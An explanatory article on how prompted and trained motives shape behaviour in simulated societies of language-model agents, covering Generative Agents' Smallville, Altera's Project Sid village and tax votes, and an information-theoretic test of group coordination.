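# Prompted and learned motivations in societies of language-model agents

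## What it means to prompt a motive and to train one

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word is given the words so far, picks one, and repeats. A language-model agent is such a model running in a loop, where its output counts as an action and the result comes back as more text. Since about 2023, researchers have put groups of these agents into simulated towns, games, markets and organisations, and have reported that the agents coordinate, take on different jobs and settle on common rules.

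An agent that shares its food may do so because a researcher wrote "you are generous" in its instructions, or because the model behind it learned to share from human text or from people's ratings of its earlier answers. Here, a *motive* is whatever makes an agent favour some outcomes over others, as judged by its behaviour. The term does not imply that the agent feels anything. A *prompted motive* is a goal, role or payoff that affects the agent only while its text is in the model's input. A *learned motive* is a tendency stored by training in the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. It affects the agent whatever goals the prompt contains.

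### From a model to an agent, and from agents to a society

*Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function without memory. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so anything new has to arrive in the input. At each step an ordinary program, which the paper calls the harness, assembles a prompt for the model to continue. The prompt opens with the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions, followed by some stored memories and a description of the present situation. The model writes a reply, such as "go to the market and buy fish". The harness carries out the action in the simulated world, records the result as an observation, adds it to the memory store and starts again.

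In most simulated societies, the model's weights don't change during the run. When an agent finds out that its neighbour cheats, its memory file gains a line but the model stays the same. The file soon grows too long for the prompt, so the harness has to select which lines to include. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) reports that many designs rank the lines by relevance, recency or importance and insert the top ones. A goal in the system prompt is therefore present at every step, while a grudge recorded in the memory file can influence the agent only when its line ranks high enough to be included.

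A simulated society is a group of language-model agents that act on one another over time in a shared environment. Often the members are separate sessions of the same model and differ only in their prompts and memories. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) would reserve the word "society" for groups with individual objectives, common rules, autonomy, and a large population with sustained interaction. They think no existing system has all four. A programming team of planner, executor and reviewer agents does not qualify, because all three serve a single goal. Most studies use the word more loosely.

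Four terms for what such groups do are easy to confuse. *Emergent behaviour* is a group pattern that arises from interaction without any single agent being told to produce it, as when walkers who each take the shortest way across a lawn wear a path that nobody planned. A *convention* is a shared choice among equally good options. When a phone call drops, for example, either person can ring back as long as the other waits. A *norm* also requires members to maintain it by reacting to violations, as when people in a queue glare at someone who pushes in, so a test for a norm has to look at what happens to the rule-breaker. *Division of labour* means that members consistently do different parts of the work, as when one flatmate always cooks and the other always washes up.

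An arrangement between flatmates is emergent if they drifted into it, but not if they are following a rota that their landlord pinned to the fridge. A system prompt can easily act as such a rota. Even without such a prompt, agents that converge on a norm may be working it out between them or reproducing one that their training text describes many times. Van Duijn and colleagues describe this as a thin line between emergence and retrieval.

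### How training leaves a tendency

Training changes weights, and it does so in three broad stages.

The first is pre-training on human text. Developers gather an enormous body of writing, most of it from the web. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that one public collection, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 85.3% of which come from a general crawl of web pages. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual token more probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum of log P(uᵢ | the tokens before uᵢ; θ), where uᵢ is the i-th token and θ stands for all the weights. If people in the training text mostly split cakes "in half", then "half" becomes a likely continuation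 of "they split the cake in". The model picks up this tendency from the frequencies in the text, without anyone setting out to teach it fairness.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting stories well requires some representation of the characters' aims. They gave a pre-trained model the opening of a story in which Linda wants a job reference from David, an ex-colleague who secretly wants the same job. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference to protect his own chances. On this account, pre-training stores patterns for many motives, both kind and ruthless, and the preceding text determines which of them appear in the output.

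The next stage is fine-tuning on preferred answers. In the simplest form, developers collect good answers and continue the same next-token training on them. Another form uses pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and adjusts the weights to make the better one more probable relative to the other. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to give small models a character, such as a sarcastic or loving one. A second model, with a description of the character in its system prompt, wrote the preferred answers, and the model in training wrote the rejected ones without that description. The model was then trained further on texts in which it described itself and talked with itself. Afterwards it showed the character without being prompted to, so a prompted motive had become a learned one.

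Commercial developers do something similar to produce what Marks and colleagues call the Assistant, the helpful character that chatbot users talk to. A chat model therefore already has this character when its system prompt is empty.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. *Controllable AI* (2026) writes the aim as maximising E[R(x)], the average reward R over outputs x that the model generates. The reward may represent human preferences, in which case this stage overlaps with the previous one, or the result of an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Because it trains the model on the model's own outputs, reinforcement learning "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). For example, a reward for sharing food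 has no effect until the model shares some, either by chance or because of earlier training.

Reward differs from *payoff*, the points or resources that an agent is told it gains or loses. A payoff is text in the model's prompt. The sentence "you receive 5 points" can change the model's next action, but it doesn't change the weights, and its effect ends when the harness drops it from the prompt.

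### How a prompt supplies a motive

The most common way to prompt a motive is with a persona, a written character with a name, a job, traits and relationships. For example, "Maria, a baker who looks after her neighbours" includes no explicit goal, so the model has to rely on its training to fill in what such a person would do.

A prompt can also state payoffs and a goal outright. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) uses a game in which two agents each demand part of a dollar. If the demands add up to a dollar or less, both agents get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. These rules set the payoffs, and a separate line states the goal: "Your goal is to maximize the amount of money you receive." Removing that line leaves the payoffs in place, and a model trained on human text may well still treat money as worth having. An even split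 is also weak evidence of motive, because a purely selfish player who expects the other to demand 50 cents does best by demanding 50 cents too.

Other prompts describe a world in which actions have consequences and let the agent decide what to do. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a large simulated economy, one agent's profile lists energy at 450 out of 500, satiety at 290 out of 500, a bank balance and a job as a stock clerk. A falling satiety figure gives the agent a reason to eat if the model treats hunger roughly as people in its training text do. The same profile records a habit of buying fish when hungry, so in this case the simulated world and the written character both give the agent a reason to eat.

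*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) examines what agents do when the prompt states no goal. Each agent was placed alone in a folder of public-service records, such as budget proposals or hospital staffing tables, and nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it. Agents produced a document or task of their own in 18.7% of runs under open prompts such as "Do what you want", compared with 86.0% under an explicit instruction to write a summary. In about a third of the open runs the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, as one might expect of models fine-tuned as assistants. The ten models also differed widely under identical open prompts. Gemma-3-12B produced something in none of its runs and Apertus-8B in 90%, though much of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. These models are small or ageing by late 2026, and the percentages may not carry over to newer ones.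 The spread still shows that training has more influence on the outcome when the prompt states no goal.

### Why the two sources are hard to separate

The word "selfish" in a prompt changes a model's behaviour because training has linked it to other text about selfish people, so every prompted motive depends on what the model learned in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, traced this link inside one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model played the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. With no persona, it gave away 46.4% on average. It gave away 49.1% when the prompt called it "generous" and 22.1% when the prompt called it "selfish".

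They then kept the word "generous" in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, but overwrote 328 of the model's internal features (recurring patterns in its activity) with the values those features take when the word is "selfish". Giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Overwriting 328 other candidate features, chosen at random, in the same way lowered it by 0.6 points. So the persona word works at least partly through structures that existed before anyone wrote the prompt.

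Text can also call up tendencies that its writer never intended. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games that differed only in their story, with the same stages and the same four kinds of action (read, talk, test and move). Agents talked most when the case was a disease outbreak, read most when it was a computer fault and ran the most tests when it was a jewel theft. For reading, talking and testing, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in behaviour as the assigned persona did. The favoured action often went with a lower success rate, which counts against the idea that agents were sensibly adapting to each case. Wang and colleagues attribute the habits to stereotypes in the pre-training text. This is plausible, but their experiment cannot establish it because they did not vary the training data.

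### One task, two prompts, two models

The remedy is to hold one source fixed and vary the other. Suppose agent A has 100 tokens and decides how many to give to agent B, which can only accept. The experimenter writes two versions of A's prompt that are identical except that one includes the sentence "Your goal is to keep as many tokens as you can", then runs both versions many times on model M and again on model N. The average gifts below are invented for illustration.

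| | Goal stated | Goal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 5 | 48 |
| Model N | 25 | 30 |

Only the sentence changes along the top row, so it accounts for the fall from 48 to 5. The 48 does not reflect training alone, since words such as "give" and "other player" are still in the prompt and may suggest sharing. The text is constant down the right-hand column, so the gap between 48 and 30 has to come from the models. The gap does not show which stage of training is responsible, because M and N differ in their pre-training text, their fine-tuning and probably their size. To find the stage, a researcher needs two versions of one model, from before and after a single stage. Comparing M with the goal to N without it cannot separate the effect of the sentence from that of the model, because both have changed.

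Testing all four cells matters because an experimenter who tested only M would conclude that stated goals govern what agents do, and one who tested only N would conclude that those goals have little effect.

Models differ in how they act when no goal is prompted, and in how much a system prompt changes their behaviour. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran the dictator game on eight models under eight system prompts, none of which set a goal for the game. Most models centred on an even split, but Qwen 2.5 7B leaned more often towards keeping the money. A long system prompt taken from the DeepSeek chatbot made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini noticeably more generous, while Claude 3 Haiku stayed near half throughout. Gemini also gave away far more when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin", so an effect found with only one wording is weak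 evidence. Einwiller and colleagues used ten wordings.

In a group, giving one agent a new model also changes the text that all the others read. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, dealt with this problem in a simulated social network by rotating which model ran which persona. With two models, the model behind an agent explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the figures were 31.7% and 5.6%. They measured popularity, which they link to writing style, so the result shows that the choice of model shapes a group but not that the models have different motives.

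Whether the persona or the model appears to matter more can depend on what is measured. *Stable Personas* (2026) scored how strongly agents expressed an assigned character and found that the persona explained about 90% of the variation and the model less than 3%. But *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that assigned traits showed up reliably in what models reported about themselves and hardly at all in behavioural tasks. The dictator game, where the word "selfish" halved the gift, looks like an exception, probably because the word bears directly on the only choice the game offers. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that personas carried over between stories when their wording named concrete actions. When they rewrote one such persona in abstract terms, its consistency across stories fell by 95%. Evidence about motives in a simulated society should therefore come from what the agents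 do, since a persona may change how they talk with little effect on how they act.

Another kind of test instills the same motive by prompting and by training, then tries to remove it. Maiya and colleagues gave three models eleven characters, once through a system prompt and once through training. They then added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. The prompted characters often reverted to the ordinary helpful assistant, while the trained ones held up better on average. However, all three models had fewer than ten billion weights, and the test measured how they answered with no other agents present.

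## Smallville: motives written as character descriptions

Smallville is a simulated town, drawn in the style of the video game The Sims, with houses, shops, a cafe and a college. In *Generative Agents* (2023), Park, Morris and colleagues put 25 language-model agents in the town and ran them for two days of game time. All 25 used gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. The run took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars.

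The researchers wrote one paragraph about each agent instead of giving the town a common goal, as the later Project Sid did. John Lin's paragraph describes a pharmacy shopkeeper who "loves to help people", lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy, and likes to discuss local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. The harness split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as one of John's first memories. It also kept a short summary of each agent that it used in many prompts. The summary always listed the agent's name, age and traits, but the harness rewrote the rest at intervals from the agent's memories, so part of the persona could change as the agent gained memories.

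A user could also give an agent a motive directly by posing as its "inner voice". When a user, posing as John's inner voice, told him that he was going to run against Sam Moore in the local election, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

Park and colleagues note that such wording is shorthand and compare their agents to animated Disney characters, whose behaviour looks believable without implying "genuine agency".

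### From a biography to an action

Each agent has a *memory stream*, a list of everything it has perceived, in plain sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty". To choose which entries went into the prompt, the harness gave each one a score with three parts:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the entry. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10, which the language model assigns when the entry is created. The model gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking a crush out. For relevance, the harness converts the entry and the situation into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. It then rescales each of the three scores so that the lowest entry gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The formula allows the scores to have different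 weights, but Park and colleagues set them all to 1.

Suppose Isabella Rodriguez, who runs the cafe, is talking to her friend Maria about Valentine's Day, and Isabella's memory stream holds only three entries. The hours, importance numbers and similarities below are invented. Each cell gives the raw value, then the rescaled value.

| Memory | Hours | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
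| Isabella wants to hold a Valentine's Day party | 24 | 0.887 → 0 | 7 → 1 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.00 |
| Maria is studying for a chemistry test | 5 | 0.975 → 0.82 | 3 → 0.20 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1.52 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 1.00 |

If the prompt has room for two entries, the harness leaves out the refrigerator, although it is the newest, and includes the wish for a party. Retrieving the wish resets its clock to zero hours, which makes it more likely to be selected next time. A motive that the harness uses once therefore tends to stay in use. A person wrote Isabella's wish, but its chance of reaching the prompt depends partly on its importance number, which reflects how important the model learned in training to consider parties.

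A second process, *reflection*, turns observations into general statements. It starts when the importance numbers of recent events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model writes three questions about the latest 100 entries. The harness retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model draws conclusions from them, for example that the student Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research. These conclusions are stored in the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. When a user asked Klaus which acquaintance he would like to spend an hour with, the version without reflection picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbour he met often but only in passing. The version with reflection picked Maria, who shared his interest in research.

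*Planning* keeps an agent's day coherent. Without it, Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00, because lunch was a plausible action each time the harness prompted the model. With planning, the model first outlines the day in five to eight broad blocks, then splits these into hours and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. When the agent notices something, the harness prompts the model to choose whether the agent carries on or reacts. If the agent reacts, the model writes a new plan from that moment on. If the agent reacts by talking to someone, the model writes each line of dialogue using the speaker's summary, the speaker's memories of the other agent and the conversation so far.

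### The party and the candidacy

Before the run, Park and colleagues gave Isabella the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at her cafe from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. Isabella then invited friends and customers as she met them, and spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating. She asked Maria to help, and Maria agreed. That evening Maria invited Klaus, and he accepted. Twelve agents had heard about the party from Isabella or others, and five of them came.

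The paper's abstract traces all this to a single notion supplied by a user, but the researchers had also written Maria's crush on Klaus into her biography. They had also fixed the time and place, so the guests didn't have to agree on either. Nobody wrote that Isabella should decorate or ask for help, that Maria should bring Klaus, or that anyone should turn up. The attendance was emergent in that sense, though the model may have retrieved much of the pattern from its training text, which contains many parties with invitations and decorations.

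The candidacy began the same way, with an entry in Sam Moore's memory that he was running for mayor. Sam told Tom about it at the grocery store, John heard it from someone else, and Tom and John later discussed Sam's chances. In one conversation, Tom told Isabella that Sam was "out of touch with the community".

To measure the spread, Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents at the end of the simulation. When an agent claimed to know the news, they searched its memory for the conversation where the agent had heard it. The number of agents who knew about the candidacy had risen from one to eight, and the number who knew about the party from one to thirteen, counting Isabella. The memory searches showed that no agent had made up its knowledge.

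Generative Agents measured new relationships by asking each agent whether it knew of each of the others. A pair counted as linked if both said yes. Network density is the share of possible pairs that are linked, 2E / (V(V − 1)) for E links among V agents, and it rose from 0.167 to 0.74. With 25 agents there are 300 possible pairs, so the number of linked pairs went from about 50 to about 222. Density measures acquaintance, which would rise in any small town where agents keep running into each other and the harness keeps starting conversations, so the increase isn't evidence that the agents wanted friends.

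Of the seven agents who knew about the party but stayed away, three said they had other commitments, such as Rajiv, a painter with a show coming up. The other four said they were interested but had not planned to go. Agents in Smallville follow their plans, so an interest that was not included in the day's plan had no effect on what they did.

All these figures come from one run. *Infected Smallville* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the party with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. In three ordinary runs, 12 or 13 agents knew about the party and six to eight came, so the original result was not a fluke. But Choi and colleagues had to change the harness. The original harness had the model answer yes or no on whether to start a conversation, and they found that small changes in the prompt's wording could flip the answer. They replaced the yes-or-no answer with a score that set the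 probability of a conversation.

They also ran the town with every agent reading a news article about a swine flu epidemic on the evening of the 13th. In these runs 8 to 13 agents still knew about the party, but only one or two came to the cafe, and in two of the three runs Isabella had postponed the event. The prompt encouraged the agents to stay away, since it included a question about how the news might affect their social lives and a remark that some neighbours had seemed unwell. When the article was about diabetes, seven agents came, so bad news about health was not enough by itself to keep them at home.

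The agents who stayed away mostly gave the flu as their reason. These answers are weak evidence about motives, because the model generates them from the agent's memories, which can include the plan to stay home. Comparing the runs gives much better evidence, because the researchers chose which article the agents read.

The number of guests is weaker evidence of what went on inside the agents. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaced all 25 agents with two formulas. One gives the probability that an agent passes on the invitation, which rises with the closeness of the tie, and the other gives the probability that an agent attends. Itkin fitted both to answers from a DeepSeek model and ran them on an assumed network of acquaintances. When each agent had about six acquaintances, 11.4 agents heard about the party and 4.5 came, close to the original 13 and 5. The match depends on the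 assumed network, because the news reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances and about 19 when each had ten. Still, the simulated agents had no reflections or daily plans, so we cannot conclude from the original counts that either was necessary.

### What the believability ratings measured

Park and colleagues' main test of the architecture was whether people found the agents believable. Each of 100 evaluators watched a replay of one agent's life, then ranked five answers to each of five interview questions, such as "Your breakfast is burning! What would you do?", from most to least believable. One answer came from the full architecture, three from ablated versions without access to some or all of the memory stream, and one from a crowdworker who had watched the replay and answered in character. The researchers converted the rankings into ratings using TrueSkill, a system for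 ranking players of online games.

| Source of the answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 |
| Without reflection | 26.88 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. Under TrueSkill's default settings, the ratings imply that the full architecture would beat the version without any memory about 93% of the time and the version without reflection about 69% of the time. So reflection made the answers modestly more believable.

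The ablations applied only to the interviews. Every agent went through the two days with the full architecture, and the researchers then removed its access to parts of its memory before interviewing it. They had a good reason, since separate runs would have diverged and the evaluators would have been comparing agents with different experiences. But the researchers never ran the town without reflection or planning, so the ratings can't show whether the party depended on either.

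The ratings also cannot show what motivated the agents. An evaluator who reads that Rajiv is too busy with his show to think about Valentine's Day can judge whether a painter might say that. But the sentence would be equally believable whether the model had weighed the show against the party or was completing a familiar pattern about busy artists. Another reason for caution is that the evaluators found the crowdworkers, the only humans in the comparison, less believable than the program, perhaps because the crowdworkers put less effort into their answers.

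Park and colleagues wanted to make believable characters for games and prototypes, so believability was a sensible measure. That measure becomes a problem when researchers use such simulations to explain or predict what a society would do. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 papers on language-model simulations relied mainly on believability for validation. It argues that exploring unknown scenarios requires plausible mechanisms, and that a simulation can produce the right outcome without them.

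### Politeness that nobody wrote in

The best evidence about motives in Smallville comes from the agents' reported failures. Park and colleagues noticed that their agents were too polite and too cooperative. Mei greeted her husband formally, asked politely about his day and ended by telling him that it had been good talking to him "as always". Isabella rarely turned down other agents' ideas for the party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event, even though they did not suit her character. Over time her interests shifted towards those of the others, and when an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was "very interested".

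Park and colleagues suspect that Isabella accepted suggestions so readily because of instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow users' requests. This is an early sign of a learned motive affecting an agent's behavior despite a prompted one. The biography described a cafe owner with her own tastes, but the underlying model had learned to go along with what people suggest. The architecture probably strengthened the effect, because each idea Isabella accepted became a memory, and the harness drew on her memories when it rewrote her summary. A habit of agreeing could therefore gradually change the persona that was supposed to govern her behavior.

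Training also influenced the agents' factual beliefs. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, which the eighteenth-century economist of that name wrote. Some agents walked into an occupied dorm bathroom, apparently because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people. Park and colleagues thought they could fix this by calling it a "one-person bathroom" in the description of the town. It is harder to guess whether a similar line in Isabella's biography, such as "turns down ideas she dislikes", would have kept working for two days, because she would have needed to act on it in every conversation.

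The same agreeableness may have helped the party succeed. Maria agreed to decorate and Klaus agreed to come, and a less agreeable model might have produced more refusals. Four agents expressed interest and then stayed away, which suggests that agreeableness affected conversation more than attendance. Park and colleagues did not run the town on a second model, so they could not separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of the biographies. The rerun by Choi and colleagues doesn't separate them either, because it changed the model and the harness together.

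## Project Sid: how a shared goal in the prompt divides the labour

In 2024 the start-up Altera placed 30 agents in a village in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials, make tools and build with blocks. The agents all had the same personality and the same goal, unlike those in Smallville, where researchers wrote a different biography for each agent. Over 20 minutes they took up jobs such as farming, mining and guarding, although nobody had assigned these. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024), Altera's technical report on its own system, describes the experiment.

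All the Minecraft results below come from the company that built the agents and chose the measures. The company's founder recalls in BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* that the team "needed to introduce things into the society" to keep it from collapsing, because groups of agents got stuck in loops such as endless polite agreement. Some of the order in these societies may come from such adjustments.

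### How an agent chooses its next goal

An Altera agent runs ten modules at once, including memory, talking, goal generation and social awareness. The modules all read from and write to a shared record of the agent's state. This lets quick modules respond to danger while slow ones plan, but their outputs can contradict one another. In the report's example, Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's talking module generates the reply "Sure thing!" while her action module makes her go exploring, so Bob tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. To address this, Altera uses a module called the Cognitive Controller, which reads a filtered part of the record, makes the main decision and passes it to the other modules.

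Designers can also influence motives through the filter. Ahn and colleagues note that always letting social information through can make an agent highly sociable. This is still a prompted motive, because it works through text that the model reads, even if the persona contains nothing about sociability.

The social awareness module keeps track of what other agents want and how they feel. In one test, a chef had to hand out a limited supply of food to four hungry characters, who showed the chef varying degrees of affection or hostility. The chef gave more to those who seemed to like the chef best. Favouring friends was not part of the task as the report describes it, so that preference probably came from training.

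In the village experiments, the harness had the model write a *social goal* for each agent every 5 to 10 seconds. The prompt contained the agent's traits, the village's common goal, a summary of what the other agents were doing, the agent's current subgoal, and an instruction to write one subgoal that served the common goal. It also contained two instructions that matter for the results, one to keep the current subgoal unless the agent had none or had already accomplished it, and one not to become a builder.

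### Thirty villagers with the same goal

The common goal was to survive together and create an efficient village. All 30 agents had the same two traits, a preference for working alone and a habit of telling others what they were doing. They also began with the same memories of where to find farmland, a pasture, a forest, a town hall and a cave full of ores. The prompt named only one occupation, builder, which it forbade, but the places in the memories suggest several others.

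After each run, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o name each agent's role from five consecutive social goals. For example, it labelled an agent a farmer when all five goals were to "focus on farming to ensure a stable food supply for the village". The labels are not always clear-cut. Ahn and colleagues say that one agent labelled an engineer could equally count as a farmer because it was planning an automated farm.

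The villages produced farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths, and most agents kept their roles over time. To measure variety, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents in role i, and the base-2 logarithm gives the entropy in bits. A village of 30 farmers has an entropy of 0. If six roles have five agents each, the entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. It would still be 2.58 bits if the agents all swapped roles every minute, so entropy alone cannot show a division of labour. The researchers also needed the record of each agent's role over time.

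With the social awareness module removed, the agents no longer formed profiles of one another, and their roles became very similar and stopped persisting. This is probably because thirty copies of one model with nearly the same prompt tend to write nearly the same goal. A summary of what the others are doing differs from agent to agent, and it can show that the village already has plenty of farmers. The prompt doesn't tell agents to choose a job that nobody else is doing, so the model must have learned that step in training.

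The agents' persistence in their jobs is less impressive, because their prompt included an instruction to keep the current subgoal. Altera reports no run without that instruction, so we can't tell how long the agents would have stayed in their jobs otherwise. In *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026), eight agents that reorganised themselves for each task used 5,006 different role names and never settled into fixed positions. But *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) reports a stable division of labour among equally skilled agents without a central coordinator. Whether agents settle into fixed roles seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

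The agents' actions largely matched their roles. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, fishers made rods and boats, and guards made fences. These actions are better evidence of a division of labour than the role labels alone, since an agent could write about farming without doing any. But the harness shows an agent its social goal whenever the agent forms an intention, so the match mainly shows that agents carried out the goals they had written. The list of roles also includes builders, which the prompt had forbidden. Either some agents ignored the instruction or GPT-4o mislabelled their roles.

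The clearest result comes from changing the common goal while keeping the rest of the configuration the same. Altera gave some villages the goal of creating a military society with strong defences, and others the goal of creating an artistic village with thriving culture. Scouts and strategists appeared only in the military villages, and curators and collectors only in the artistic ones. The goal in the prompt therefore determined which kinds of jobs appeared. It mentions strong defences but not scouts, so the model supplied the details.

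Each condition was run three times, so these differences are only suggestive. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lack robust drives of their own, such as survival or curiosity, and that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how a society would invent its institutions from nothing.

### Three agents with an opinion on taxes

In a second experiment, 25 ordinary agents lived under a written constitution that required them to put 20% of their possessions into a community chest. Every two minutes they received a signal to pay. Three more agents, called *influencers*, had opinions about taxes written into their prompts. One opponent, Thorin, thought that 20% was incredibly high and that the rate should be around 5–10%. One supporter, Lira, wanted at least 25%. An election manager, also an agent, turned the citizens' comments into amendments and counted the votes. The new constitution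 took effect halfway through the 20-minute run.

Before the change, the citizens paid about 20% on average. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the citizens voted for a rate of 5–10%, and payments fell to 9%. Payments fell across four runs with anti-tax influencers and rose across four runs with pro-tax influencers.

In a control experiment, the researchers kept the constitution frozen despite the citizens' comments, and payments stayed the same while the law still required 20%. So the influencers lowered payments only by changing the law. They changed what the citizens asked and voted for, the vote changed the law, and the citizens followed the new law. The new rate matches the range in Thorin's prompt exactly. A number that a researcher wrote into an influencer's persona seems to have passed through conversation and a vote into the constitution, which every citizen read.

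The researchers also wrote the procedure for amendments and the prompt that collected the citizens' comments. The prompt included the questions "What should change?" and "What do you think limits you?", which invite complaints. The researchers did not specify how each citizen would vote.

Altera left out police to keep the experiment simple, so the citizens probably did not pay out of fear of punishment. A simpler explanation is that the model had learned to follow written instructions, and both the constitution and the payment signal are instructions. For the same reason, the tax is not a norm in the sense used here. Nobody is reported to have reacted to a citizen who failed to pay, although one guard chose to watch over the chests in several runs.

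When Altera removed the social, goal and grounding modules, the direction of the change in payments after the vote no longer depended on which side the influencers took, and payments rose in both cases.

A larger simulation with 500 agents used the same method to spread a religion. Twenty agents had prompts that made them eager to convert others to Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships a Flying Spaghetti Monster. The number of converts rose throughout, but any agent that used the words "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" counted as a convert, even if it used them to turn a priest down. The tax experiment is much more informative because it measured what agents gave up.

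### Testing whether a group is more than its members

Entropy can show that agents do different things, but not that their actions fit together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether agents' actions fit together, using a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the sum has to equal a hidden target. They don't know how many players there are or what the others chose. After each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

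Agents that all behave alike do badly in this game. If two agents with a target of 25 always make the same guess, their sum is always even, so they can alternate forever between 12 each (too low) and 13 each (too high). They succeed only if one stays at 12 while the other moves to 13.

Riedl's test uses *mutual information*, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces our uncertainty about B. Let V be the state of the whole group, here the gap between its sum and the target, and let Xₖ be the guess of agent k. In its simplest form the score is:

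S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its next one. The sum totals how well each agent's guess alone predicts that next state. A positive score means the group's present state contains information about its next state that the agents' guesses, taken one at a time, do not.

Two invented pairs of agents show how this works. The first pair are copies that both guess high in one round and low in the next, and V records whether their total is high or low. In the second pair, each agent's guess looks like a coin flip, but the two guesses match in one round and differ in the next, and V records whether they match.

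| | Copies | Coordinated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Group state predicts next state | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Agent 1 alone predicts it | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Agent 2 alone predicts it | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Score S | −1 | 1 |

Either copy is enough to predict what comes next, so the second adds nothing. In the coordinated pair, one agent's guess helps us predict only when we also see the other's. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, call the information from the copies *redundant* and the information from the coordinated pair *synergistic*. They point out that clones can only produce redundant information, so a group's members must differ in some way before the group can be more than their sum. Because the score subtracts redundant information once for every agent that has it, a group with both kinds can still score below zero.

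Riedl ran 200 groups with GPT-4.1 under each of three prompts. Every prompt included the goal of helping the group and an instruction to start from the midpoint of the remaining range. The plain prompt contained nothing else. The second added a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third added a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might guess.

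To rule out chance, Riedl compared each group's score with scores from shuffled versions of its own data. Pooled over all groups, the scores were higher than the shuffled ones under every prompt. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. In a second test, on pairs of agents, about 32% of groups passed. When Riedl used finer categories and a stricter comparison that accounted for agents following the feedback independently, only the groups whose agents were told to think about the other agents passed. So the evidence for synergy under the plain prompt depends on the estimation method.

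The prompts had a clearer effect on coordination. With personas, more groups contained agents that consistently guessed higher or lower than the others, and telling agents to think about the others increased this further. The guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error only when agents had that instruction. One agent reasoned that if others picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

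Much of this was written into the prompt, however. The third prompt instructed agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to "complement the group", which is close to an explicit request for a division of labour. The personas seem to have mattered only because they differed. Riedl found no sign that any particular persona, or a more varied mix of them, affected success. Each biography presumably gave the model a character to stay consistent with, whether it described an engineer or a cattle rancher.

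The better-coordinated groups did not win significantly more often. Riedl found that success rose only where synergy and redundancy occurred together, which fits the idea that a team needs both different contributions and a common aim. That result comes from a statistical model of a single game, so it needs more evidence.

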